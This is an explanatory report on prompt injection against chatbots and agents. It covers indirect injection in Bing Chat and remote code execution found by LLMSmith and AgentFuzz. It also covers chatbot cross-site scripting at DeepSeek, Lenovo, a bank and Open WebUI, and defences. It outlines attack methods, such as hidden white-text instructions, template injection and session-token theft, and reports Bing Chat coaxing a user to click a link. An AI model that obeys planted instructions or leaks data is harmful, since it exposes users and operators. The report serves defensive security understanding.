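# Manipulated chatbots and attacks on web servers: whether injected prompts can produce working exploits, and how much AI models help attackers

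## How a chatbot's output could reach a vulnerable server

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker supplies text that the model follows as an instruction, and the software then does something its owner or user did not want. Language models can also write code that attacks other computers, so an attacker might be able to manipulate a chatbot into producing an exploit (input or code that abuses a flaw in software) that could then break into a web server. Several things have to happen between the chatbot's reply and the break-in, and some are much harder than others.

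### Web requests, PHP and unpatched servers

A web server is a computer that answers requests from browsers. When someone opens a page, the browser sends a request that contains the page's address and often other data, such as a search term, the fields of a login form or a cookie that identifies the visitor. On a site written in the programming language PHP, the server passes the request to the PHP interpreter, which runs the site's program. The program may look up records in a database or read files, and assembles a page from the results. All of this happens on the server. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* explains that the browser receives only the output, which is HTML (the markup that browsers display) or other data.

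Strangers therefore decide what goes into the request, while the program that processes it has access to the site's database, files and passwords. If the program or its underlying interpreter mishandles unusual input, a stranger may be able to run their own commands on the server. Security researchers call this remote code execution. The intruder can then copy the database, alter the pages visitors see, or move on to other machines in the same network.

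PHP matters because so much of the web runs on it. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of server-side programming languages for websites* (2026) reports that, on 26 August 2026, PHP was used by 70.2% of the websites whose server-side language the survey could identify. JavaScript came second, at 7.2%. According to W3Techs' *Technologies Overview*, the survey covers only sites with meaningful content, leaves out duplicates and redirected domains, and treats all the subdomains of a hosting service as one site. A site counts as a PHP site if any of its pages uses the language. The 70.2% is therefore not a share of servers or traffic, and it does not measure how many sites an attacker could break into.

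The share of sites running old PHP versions is a better indication of that. On 22 August 2026, 28.9% of PHP sites ran version 7 and 7.9% ran version 5, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics of PHP for websites* (2026). The PHP project no longer supports either version, as Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes, although some Linux distributions and long-term support vendors offer fixes adapted to them.

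A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch when someone finds or uses it. Once the maintainers publish a fix, usually with a public identifier (a CVE number), the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, but attackers can still exploit it on any server whose administrator has not installed the fix. To use a zero-day, an attacker must first discover the flaw. The patch and advisories for a known vulnerability already indicate where the flaw is, but the attacker still needs working code and a list of unpatched servers. The PHP flaws published in October 2026 went through both stages within days. According to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), Amazon's decoy servers recorded attacks four days before the patch, and about 32.5 million services still reported vulnerable versions nearly a week after it.

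### Why models mix up instructions and data

Long before chatbots, web developers faced a similar problem called SQL injection, named after the language used for database commands. A site that builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed can end up executing the visitor's text as part of the command. The software developer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" by analogy in September 2022. Willison (2025) explains in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that chatbot applications also paste text together: the application adds the user's message or the contents of a document to the developer's instructions, and the model receives it all as one run of text.

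Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent defence against prompt injection. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this argument in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score job applications. A candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it has turned data into an instruction.

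The CV is a case of indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in something the model will later read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. Most earlier work had assumed direct injection, in which the attacker types into the chat. The researchers tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. They put instructions in parts of a page that a human reader would not see, and Bing Chat followed them. In one session, it got a user who had asked about the weather to give a name, then urged the user to click a link that contained it. In most cases the planted instruction kept its effect for the rest of the conversation. Requests that Bing Chat's filters blocked in the chat window got through when they were placed in a page.

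Greshake's team also built mock applications with email, memory and web access, in which a planted message could make the model forward it to everyone in the address book. Injections against GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, worked in small examples but lost much of their effect inside larger programs. The paper reports demonstrations rather than success rates, and the models it tested are long obsolete. Its examples have held up less well than its central observation that, when a model can take actions, having it read an untrusted page is close to running an untrusted program.

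Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found none that could do so reliably. Rewording the prompts and retraining the models either failed to fix the problem or made the models less useful. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks. According to Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025), the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority of the 12 had near-zero failure rates in their original tests. The results differed because the original tests used fixed attacks, while this team kept adjusting its attacks until something worked.

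Even a filter that stops 99% of attempts is not enough against a persistent attacker. If each new wording is an independent try, an attacker who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly rates labels and separators in the prompt as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in current designs, because they represent trusted and untrusted text in the same way and process them together. Even if the proof is correct, it does not establish how rare successful attacks could become, and it does not cover future designs that keep the two kinds of text apart.

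Willison (2024) distinguishes injection from jailbreaking, which people often confuse with it. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that a model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. Injection needs an application that mixes trusted and untrusted text, and the attacker works against the wishes of whoever owns or uses that application. An injected instruction may be harmless in itself, in which case safety training would not stop the model from following it. For example, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, hid a line in white text on his web page asking Bing to mention cows, and a biography that the model later generated mentioned them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023).

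### Five links between a prompt and a break-in

For a manipulated chatbot to compromise a server, five things have to be true together:

1. Steering: an attacker gets the model to follow the attacker's text.
2. Output: the model emits harmful code, where it might have refused or written something else.
3. Working code: the code does what the attacker needs it to do.
4. Delivery: something carries the code to a target.
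5. A vulnerable target: the target has the flaw that the code abuses, and no patch or filter stands in the way.

The research on prompt injection is about steering a chatbot, and it shows that attackers have a good chance of succeeding. But even if the chatbot then writes a working exploit, that exploit is only text. It doesn't reach a server until a person copies the code and runs it, or a program acts on the reply without anyone reading it first.

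Developers connect language models to databases, command shells, template engines and browsers, any of which may act on the text it receives. Such a component is called a sink. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used guidance on web security, lists *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* among its ten main risks for language-model applications. It defines this weakness as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before other components receive it. Output passed straight to a command shell can lead to remote code execution. In a browser, it can lead to cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs as if it came from the site the person is visiting. In a database, it can lead to SQL injection.

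These are old weaknesses with a new source of input. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier surveys for treating the model as the place where an attack ends, when it is often a route to ordinary web flaws. Nobody knows how to make a model immune to manipulation, but developers have known for years how to stop a database or web page that expects plain data from executing whatever text it receives. OWASP advises them to treat the model like any other user and check its output accordingly.

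### Three different targets

"A chatbot attacks a server" can describe three quite different events, depending on what the output hits.

| Target | What delivers the output | What has to be vulnerable | What the code has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's own application | The application itself, when it passes the reply to a shell, database or template engine | The application's handling of replies | Often no more than an ordinary command |
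| The user's browser | The page that displays the reply | A page that inserts the reply without neutralising any script in it | A short script that acts with the user's login |
| An unrelated server | A person, or an agent with network access | The other server's software | Abuse of a specific flaw in a specific version |

An attack on the chatbot's own application can succeed with very simple code. If a developer has built a service that runs whatever the model writes, the service itself delivers the attacker's code, and the attacker needs no flaw in PHP or any other language. As in the browser case, the model's skill at writing exploits hardly matters, because a weak model can produce the few words required.

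To attack an unrelated server, the code must exploit software that other people wrote and may have patched, so the model's quality matters a lot. A person or an agent must also deliver the code. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output causes actions such as web requests or commands. A chatbot that can only display text cannot itself reach a third party's server, however thoroughly an attacker has steered it.

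### What injection gives an attacker who could simply ask

An attacker who wants exploit code has easier ways to get it than manipulating somebody else's chatbot. The attacker can open an account with a model provider and ask, try a jailbreak if the model refuses, or download a model and run it privately. Injecting prompts into a customer-service bot would produce the same kind of text, but through a narrower channel and from a model that someone else chose and configured. Greshake found that planted text got past Bing Chat's filters. But an attacker who plants a page and then asks a chatbot to read it is both author and user, so this is a jailbreak with extra steps.

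An assistant inside a company may have access that an outside attacker lacks, including passwords, private files and internal servers that a firewall hides from the internet. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" deputies. To estimate the possible damage, he says, developers should assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use.

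In 2025, researchers at the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that took little code and no exploit in the usual sense. They posted a request in the public comments of a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An agent with access to the project owner's private repositories read the request and followed it, publishing descriptions of those repositories where anyone could see them. Willison uses the case to illustrate three conditions that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, but an agent that can delete or change things may still do harm.

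An outsider cannot reach an unpatched PHP server on an internal network, but the company's agent can, so an attacker could use an injected prompt to make the agent deliver an exploit. The attacker could write the exploit beforehand rather than rely on the model for it. A more capable model could also adapt when the prepared code fails, and Greshake's team had already noticed in 2023 that an attacker could state a goal and leave the method to the model. The defence therefore depends more on limiting the agent's permissions than on controlling its prompts. David C endorses a principle from an exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. An agent would then have no access to internal servers while reading a stranger's email.

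### Uplift, and for whom

Uplift is what an attacker achieves with a model beyond what the same attacker would achieve without it. Attackers without a model still have search engines, published exploit code, automated scanners and each other, so a model that can reproduce an exploit already available online provides almost no uplift by doing so. To measure uplift, researchers would give comparable people the same targets, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results. A report that an attacker used a model lacks this comparison, so it cannot establish what the model contributed.

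How much a model helps should also depend on the attacker's skill. Help with a known vulnerability could let a novice carry out an attack that would otherwise fail. The novice may still not know which servers to choose or what to do once inside, so an agent that handles those steps would help more than one good piece of code. A skilled criminal can already exploit published flaws, but a model would probably let them have working code sooner after a patch appears and attack more servers before administrators install it.

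A state team has specialists, money and perhaps a stock of zero-days, so help with routine code is worth little to it. To be useful, a model would have to help it find flaws that experts have missed or exploit a flaw thought to be unusable. Researchers at the security company Wiz said that building an exploit for the October 2026 PHP flaws was at the edge of human ability and that frontier models had substantially lowered the barrier, as Help Net Security reported. This is expert opinion about one success, with no comparison to a similar team working on the same flaws without a model. It also concerns people who used a model openly for research, without prompt injection.

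## Applications that execute the code a chatbot writes

Language models make mistakes in arithmetic, so developers who need reliable answers often have the model write a short program, which they then run. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a maths website where a visitor types a problem in ordinary words, the site sends it to a model, and the site runs the code the model returns. Similarly, when a user asks a data-analysis assistant a question about a spreadsheet, the model writes code to answer it.

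A visitor can just as easily ask for code that copies or encrypts the site's database. If the model writes that code, the server runs it too.

The attacker needs no zero-day in PHP, Python or the operating system, because the interpreter is doing its normal job of running the program it receives. The flaw is in the application, which lets the attacker decide what that program is. Installing every update for the server and its interpreter would not fix it.

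### Tracing the path from a prompt to running code

Many developers use a framework, a library of ready-made parts such as LangChain or LlamaIndex, to connect the model to an interpreter. A single call to the framework can set up an assistant that answers questions about a table by running code, and any flaw in that part of the framework carries over to the applications that use it. Liu, Deng and colleagues built LLMSmith to find such flaws, as described in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023).

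LLMSmith works backwards from the Python functions that execute text as code or pass it to the operating system. It searches the framework's source for every function that calls them, then for the callers of those functions, and so on, until it reaches one that application developers use and that accepts a user's input. The search doesn't establish whether the user's text can reach the dangerous function at the end of the path, so the researchers checked each path by hand. They found 51 paths in 11 frameworks, and 44 of them could be used to run arbitrary code. The other seven included paths where users had no control over the text that reached the dangerous function, and paths where the framework had effective protection.

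The team identified 20 vulnerabilities from these paths. Nineteen allow remote code execution and one lets an attacker read and write files. Framework developers confirmed 17 of them, and the team received credit for 13 CVE numbers, six of them with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The paper's breakdown places the vulnerabilities in ten frameworks. Its summary gives 11, but the breakdown lists none for Auto-GPT, which ran code in an isolated container. Three of the 20 don't involve a prompt, because the attacker supplies a file for the framework to load or sends a request directly to its programming interface.

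Other papers give lower figures for the same work. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports an earlier count of 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, and *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) reports 11 CVE numbers.

The researchers then looked for applications the public could reach online. They searched GitHub for projects that used any of six vulnerable functions and kept 24 with a public site. They found another 27 through app directories and social networks, mostly without public source code.

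Before attacking an application, the researchers had to find out whether it ran code at all, because a model asked for a program's output may make up a plausible answer. They therefore requested results that a model can hardly guess, such as the hash of a random string (a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the text). Twenty applications passed this test, and 16 allowed the researchers to run commands on the server.

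| Result in the tests by Liu, Deng and colleagues | Source code public from the start (24) | Found through directories and social networks (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution | 13 | 3 |
| SQL injection only | 1 | 0 |
| Application crashed or malfunctioned | 7 | 6 |
| Application could not run code | 1 | 9 |
| Application restricted what users could type | 1 | 2 |
| Protection around code execution held | 0 | 2 |
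| Other or unknown obstacle | 1 | 5 |

The attacks succeeded against a third of the applications, but the team chose applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so this figure does not estimate how common the problem is. Comparing the 16 successes with the 20 applications that appeared to run code is more informative, and suggests that, in this period, an application that ran model-written code usually ran an attacker's code as well. Liu, Deng and colleagues attribute the higher success rate in the first group to their ability to read the source code. That probably helped, but part of the gap arose because nine of the 27 applications in the second group had no code execution to abuse.

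A plain request worked on seven of the 16 applications. For another seven, the researchers had to add wording that overrode the developer's instructions or the model's safety training, and for the remaining two they had to get around restrictions on the code. Some frameworks had an accidental defence. PandasAI, a data-analysis framework, places the user's question inside a much longer set of instructions, and the model often gave too little weight to the short malicious request to carry it out. Extra wording overcame this too.

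The study dates from the GPT-3.5 period, and current models may refuse more of these requests. But refusal is a weak safeguard here, because code that lists files or reads a setting is routine in a data-analysis tool, so a model has little reason to refuse to write it.

### From one command to the whole server

Fourteen of the 16 applications let the researchers open a lasting remote connection and take control of the server. On four, they could also get root access, the unrestricted rights of an administrator. Two of these already ran as root, and the other two had badly set file permissions.

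An intruder with this access can affect other users, whereas an ordinary jailbreak affects only the attacker's own conversation. On a local copy of one application, the team altered the program to record the API keys (passwords for paid access to a model) that other users entered. The application continued to work normally, so users would have had no sign of the theft.

The security company NetSPI describes a complete attack of this kind in *Exploiting a Generative AI Chatbot*. The target was a chatbot that NetSPI had built with common weaknesses, not a commercial product. It required no login and had a maths feature that ran Python. The testers asked it to do a calculation, then to run code that would reveal which account the server was using. Sometimes the chatbot explained the code instead of running it, but repeating the request often worked.

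The replies alone could not prove that any code had run, so the testers asked for code that would contact a computer they controlled, and that computer received a request from the chatbot's server. They then took over the server with root access. It was hosted in Amazon's cloud, where an internal service gives servers temporary credentials. The testers had the chatbot fetch those credentials, which let them act in the cloud account with the server's permissions. The test used a deliberately weak system and does not measure how many companies run one like it, but it shows how attackers could get into a company's cloud account through a calculator.

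### Template engines and tool servers

Unlike the maths website, which runs generated code on purpose, some applications run it by accident because a developer passes the model's reply to a component without realising that the component might execute it. Security researchers call these flaws taint-style vulnerabilities. The researchers treat a stranger's input as tainted and trace it through the program to see whether it reaches a sink (here, a component that can execute text) without being checked.

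*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that searches for these vulnerabilities. A fuzzer tests software by feeding it many generated inputs. Ordinary fuzzers scramble bytes, which doesn't work on an agent that expects a sensible request. AgentFuzz has a language model write requests based on the names of the agent's tools, measures how close each request comes to a sink (an operation that is dangerous to run on untrusted input), and rewrites the promising ones.

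The researchers ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents that offered a web service, all using GPT-4o. It found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, and the team confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable. Exploiting 14 of the vulnerabilities required wording that overrode the model's instructions, and exploiting five required a way around a sandbox. The count of CVE numbers is 23 in the paper's abstract but 27 in a later passage.

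LLMSmith found only ten of these vulnerabilities on the same agents, along with 332 false alarms. It missed 16 of the others because it looked for only three dangerous functions, so the earlier study probably understated the number of routes to a sink. The researchers also checked a random sample of 83 places that AgentFuzz had passed as safe and found one real flaw, where an agent stored the attacker's text and executed it only at the next request. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) examines vulnerabilities that arise when an agent uses several tools in sequence.

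One of the 34 vulnerabilities involved a template engine, a component that builds pages or messages from a layout with placeholders, such as a greeting with a placeholder for the customer's name. Many engines can also evaluate expressions in the layout, for example to add up prices. The engine prints text that a developer passes as the value of a placeholder, but if the developer passes the same text as the layout, the engine evaluates any expression it contains.

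An agent with more than 160,000 stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity) used the template engine Jinja2 to fill in text, but passed it the model's reply as the template. An attacker who got the model to include a suitable expression in its reply could use it to reach Python's system functions and run commands on the server.

The flaw, called server-side template injection, is older than chatbots. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian include Twig, a template engine for PHP, among the engines it can affect. Developers can avoid it by keeping the template fixed and passing the chatbot's reply only as a value, much as a parameterised query keeps a visitor's text out of a database command.

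Tool servers, which are programs that carry out actions for a model, can have a similar flaw. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The model names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a file name or a search term, and the server runs the tool. If the server pastes those arguments into a command line, the command shell may interpret part of an argument as a second command. It is safer to pass the program's name and each argument to the operating system separately.

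CVE-2025-5277 is a flaw of this type in aws-mcp-server, a tool server for Amazon's cloud services. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025), an attacker can write a prompt that runs arbitrary commands on the host once the MCP client (the assistant's side) accesses it. The attacker therefore doesn't need to be the user and can plant the prompt in text the client will access. GCVE (2025) credits Raul Onitza-Klugman of the security company Snyk with the discovery and lists all versions before 1.3.0 as affected. The commands run on the machine that hosts the tool server, which may be an employee's own computer rather than a web server.

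Nobody designed the template feature or the tool server to run a stranger's commands, so the flaws that allowed this were real vulnerabilities. They were zero-days in the applications until the developers learned of them and issued fixes.

### Known cases and evidence of real attacks

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers independently judged whether exploiting each one depended on something a model did, and only 41 qualified. In 20 of them, the application executed code or an expression that the model had generated. Another seven involved database queries generated by the model, and seven more depended on the model's choice of a tool or the tool's arguments.

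AI software therefore has many more ordinary vulnerabilities than ones that depend on a model, and an attacker can exploit the ordinary ones without manipulating a chatbot. However, 51.2% of the 41 model-dependent vulnerabilities were rated critical, a much larger share than among conventional ones. The true number is probably higher than 41, because the team left out unclear cases and because flaws in assistants that companies build for themselves rarely get CVE numbers.

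Three cases from 2025 show where the problem turns up:

- CVE-2025-46725 affected Langroid, a framework in which LLMSmith had already found a different flaw. An attacker could induce a document-search agent to produce an expression that a data-analysis library then evaluated.
- CVE-2025-5273 affected mcp-markdownify-server, another tool server, and depended on the actions the model selected.
- CVE-2025-9141 affected vLLM, software for running language models, in the part that interprets a model's requests to use tools.

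Researchers carried out the attacks in all these studies, and success in a test does not show that criminals have used the same method. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025) reproduces the one official assessment of that flaw, an entry by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which lists exploitation as "none". The entry is weak evidence because it appears to date from the day the flaw became public, since GCVE's record shows its last update 13 minutes after publication.

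Exploit Intel also lists a score of about 1% from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. OSV's severity score of 9.4 measures possible damage, so it doesn't conflict with the low EPSS score.

### What sandboxes and other defences leave open

The surest defence is to remove the function that executes code. A calculator needs only arithmetic, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing Python's general evaluation function with one that accepts only numerical expressions. In BiSheng, one of the agents they tested, a filter let only certain numbers reach one of the evaluation functions, and the researchers judged that function secure.

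Removing the function doesn't help a product whose purpose is to write and run programs. Removing or restricting one function also doesn't protect the others. The same version of BiSheng had seven vulnerabilities elsewhere, the most of any agent in the study.

If an application has to run generated code, developers can run that code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can do. The weakest kind is a filter inside the programming language that forbids certain words and functions. PandasAI had one, and Liu, Deng and colleagues broke out of it because Python offers many indirect routes to the same system functions, and a filter has to block them all. After LlamaIndex fixed a flaw that the team had reported, the team got around the fix through a third-party library that the framework allowed.

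A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, so commands that run inside it don't automatically reach the rest of the machine. Auto-GPT's containers stopped the attacks that LLMSmith's analysis had suggested, but other researchers had earlier found that an attacker could escape by overwriting the file that configured the container (CVE-2023-37273). Starting a new container for each piece of code also slows the application, which discourages developers from using containers.

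An attacker who can't leave the container may still find something valuable in it, such as an API key or a connection to a customer database. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also found agents whose developers had isolated the code-execution tool but left vulnerable sinks in other parts, such as the component that reads the model's replies. If the isolated environment has no limits on memory and processor time, an attacker can also exhaust the machine's resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports 36 vulnerabilities of this kind in 16 of 20 popular agents.

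Restricted privileges limit the damage when a sandbox fails or doesn't exist. NetSPI would have gained much less if the application had run under an ordinary account, been unable to change its own program files and held no cloud credentials. Blocking the server's connections to unknown addresses also makes it harder for an intruder to set up a remote connection or send data out. But developers can't remove permissions that the application needs. An assistant that answers questions about customer records must be able to read them, so injected code can read them too.

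Some developers rely on the model to protect the application. TaskWeaver, an agent maintained by Microsoft, instructed its model to reject requests that posed security risks, but testing with AgentFuzz still revealed an exploitable vulnerability. Such an instruction may stop clumsy attempts, but it depends on the model, which the attacker is trying to manipulate.

Repairs are difficult partly because the feature that makes an application vulnerable is often also what makes it useful. Ma and colleagues tried 20 combinations of automated repair tools and models on their collection. The tools did worse on vulnerabilities that depend on a model than on conventional ones. On average, 72.3% of the patches they generated passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function but not both, so they left the vulnerability open or broke the feature.

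Two of the applications that withstood LLMSmith ran the generated code on the visitor's computer instead of on the server, using Pyodide, a version of Python that runs inside a web browser. An attacker who types a malicious request therefore affects only their own browser. But if the instruction comes from a planted document, the code runs in the browser of whoever asked the chatbot to read it. Pyodide also supports fewer libraries than a normal Python installation, and the first visit can be slow because the browser may have to download an entire Python interpreter.

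## Chatbot replies that run as scripts in the browser

A script that runs in someone's browser can use the site with that person's login, though it can't take over the server directly. Chatbot pages are exposed to such scripts because they usually display replies as HTML, which can contain scripts. Models usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, tables and links, and the page converts it to HTML. Unless the page neutralises a script first, the browser runs it, because it can't distinguish inserted text from the rest of the page, as Charles University's *Web Browser* explains.

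The session token is often the most valuable thing a script can steal. The browser stores this value after login and sends it with later requests so that the site recognises the user. Anyone with a copy can usually use the account without a password until the token expires.

### DeepSeek and the uploaded document

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who tests AI products, found such a flaw in DeepSeek's chat website in late 2024. In *DeepSeek AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he describes asking the chatbot for examples of cross-site scripting code. The page ran one of the examples instead of displaying it.

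So far Rehberger had attacked only his own account. To reach someone else's, he needed to get his text into that person's chat, and DeepSeek let users upload documents for analysis. He prepared a text file with instructions that led the model to output web content containing a script. He disguised the code in the file because models and web filters often reject obvious attack code. The page inserted the model's output as HTML, and the script read the session token, which DeepSeek kept in browser storage open to any script on the page.

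An attacker needed only the token to take over the session. Rehberger's script only displayed it on the screen. A real attacker would also have had to send it to their own computer, which he describes as an easy addition. The victim would have had to upload the attacker's file, but people often ask chatbots about documents they received from others.

Rehberger could not find a dedicated channel for security reports, so he used the site's contact form. DeepSeek exchanged a few messages with him and fixed the flaw a day later. Vumetric's *Researchers Uncover Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in DeepSeek and Claude AI* (2024), a listing of press coverage from 9 December, describes it as patched. N45HT's *Hacking AI with Markdown* reports another script flaw in DeepSeek's chat, which took effect only if the user activated it. DeepSeek fixed it by sanitising the Markdown.

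### Lenovo and the support agent's browser

Cross-site scripting can be reflected or stored. According to the programming course CodePath, a reflected script runs as soon as the site receives the attacker's data and returns it in a page, while a stored script runs later, when someone retrieves the saved data. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian class the DeepSeek case as reflected because the page displayed the model's output immediately. They say the same output would become a stored attack if an application saved it in a ticket, report or chat history and later showed it to another user without sanitising it.

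Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, Lena, which ran on GPT-4, had this stored form of the flaw. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how the outlet's researchers got Lena to answer a product question in HTML. The reply contained markup that made the browser send its session cookies to a server the researchers controlled. Lenovo's system did not remove the markup or restrict what it could load, and it saved the reply in the chat history.

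An attacker could then ask for a human agent. When the agent opened the conversation, the saved reply would also run in the agent's browser and send the agent's cookies to the attacker. The attacker could use them to log in to the support platform as the agent and perhaps read other customers' chats. Cybernews doesn't report that its researchers entered the platform.

The researchers also suggest that an attacker might have been able to run system commands and install a backdoor, but they didn't try it. Browsers normally prevent a web page's script from running commands on the computer, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw, or a function in the support platform that ran commands for logged-in staff.

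According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot could let hackers run malicious*, the researchers found and reported the flaw on 22 July 2025. Lenovo acknowledged the report on 6 August and had mitigated the flaw by 18 August.

A stored script is usually more dangerous than a reflected one because the attacker doesn't need the victim to submit anything. The script runs when someone opens the record that contains it, and the attacker can choose a kind of record that staff have to read. Staff accounts can normally see and change far more than customer accounts can.

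### From one's own chat to someone else's

If the attacker had not asked Lena for a human, the script would have run only in the attacker's own browser and stolen a token the attacker already had. Security researchers call this self-XSS, and it harms nobody else. Eurostar's chatbot had a flaw of this kind, which the security company Pen Test Partners first reported in mid-June 2025. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* adds that the site also did not verify the identifiers of conversations and messages. This might have let an attacker place a script in another customer's chat. But according to mldangelo, a personal site that examined the report, Pen Test Partners never showed this, since testing access to other users' chats was out of scope. The chatbot also had no connection to sensitive customer data, as SiliconANGLE (2025) notes.

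Self-XSS becomes an attack on others when the script, or the instructions for producing it, reaches another person's session. In a DeepSeek-style attack, a document carries the script or instructions there, and at Lenovo the transfer to a support agent would have done so.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a flaw in a bank's chatbot that exposed customers to attack through their incoming payments. The security company was itself a business customer of the bank. The chatbot could read customer data and take actions such as adding a payee, and one of the company's researchers got a script to run within two minutes of first using it. The bank initially replied that the flaw affected only the user's own account, not other customers.

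The researchers had already shown otherwise by hiding instructions in an invoice as white text on a white background. When a customer asked the assistant to add the payee from the invoice, the script ran in the customer's session. The researchers also sent two one-cent transfers with instructions in the payment references. Payment references can't contain the characters that mark HTML tags, so they would normally be harmless on a web page, but the researchers used substitutes that the model converted back.

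The payment attack was less complete than the invoice attack. To avoid sending many strange payments through a live banking system, the researchers repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own request, so their recorded demonstration doesn't show that the payments alone would have been enough. Their script retrieved only the user's email address, but they say multi-factor authentication was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account. They reported the flaw on 13 July 2026, and the bank fixed it on 15 July, within hours of acknowledging the report.

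Quarkslab, another security company, used a link instead. Its testers had permission to attack a client's live system, which they later recreated as a fictional medical assistant so they could publish the attack. They could run a script in their own conversation, and each conversation had a predictable web address. The server didn't check whether the person opening that address owned the conversation. An attacker could send the link to a logged-in doctor or administrator, and the script would run in that person's browser when they opened it. The testers could take over the platform if an administrator clicked the link once.

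### From an administrator's browser to the server

An attacker who can use an administrator's session can also run commands on the server if the application lets administrators install code. Open WebUI, a program that organisations use to host their own chatbot, allows this. CraftedSignal's *Open WebUI Stored XSS Leads to Account Takeover and RCE (CVE-2025-46719)* (2026) describes a flaw in versions before 0.6.6 that let an attacker store a script in a chat transcript. If an administrator viewed the transcript, the script could use the administrator's login to add a malicious Python function, which then ran on the server.

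A later flaw, CVE-2026-59214, involved Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in the browser. According to CraftedSignal's *Open WebUI* (2026), a user with few privileges could place Python code in a chat message. If an administrator clicked "Run", the code ran in the administrator's browser, as intended, but could also send requests to Open WebUI with the administrator's login. Those requests could create functions that ran the attacker's commands on the server. Version 0.10.0 blocked this attack.

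The attacker doesn't need to manipulate a model in these two cases, because an ordinary user can write the message. *CVE-2025-64496* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a third route, in which the attacker runs the model. If a user connected Open WebUI to the attacker's model server, that server could send scripts to the user's browser. Combined with the same functions feature, this could lead to remote code execution. The connection feature was off by default, and the user had to add the attacker's address.

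### Encoding, sanitising and content security policy

Output encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as the angle brackets around a tag, with codes that display them. The browser then shows a script in the reply as text instead of running it. When the researchers retested the bank's assistant, its replies now always seemed to be encoded, so the bank appears to have adopted this fix.

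The right encoding depends on where the page puts the text. Microsoft (2026) notes that HTML encoding doesn't make text safe to insert into a script. Many web frameworks encode text automatically, but OWASP warns in its *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* that developers sometimes need to do things that this protection doesn't cover.

Developers have a reason to leave chatbot replies unencoded, because encoding a finished reply would turn its tables and links into visible code. It is safer to encode any HTML the model wrote and let the Markdown converter create the formatting. According to Escape, a company that sells automated security testing, the widely used converter react-markdown does this by default. Escape found stored cross-site scripting in the customer chats of two unrelated companies, both of which had added a plug-in that turned the model's HTML back into live page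 elements.

If a page has to accept HTML from the model, the developer can sanitise it by removing every tag and attribute that isn't on a list of harmless ones. This stops scripts while preserving the formatting. A list of forbidden items is weaker, because an attacker needs only one harmful item that the developer forgot to list. Escape also warns that a sanitiser does nothing if it runs before the plug-in that makes the HTML live. Some chat pages display a reply piece by piece as the model produces it, so a sanitiser that checks only the finished reply may act too late.

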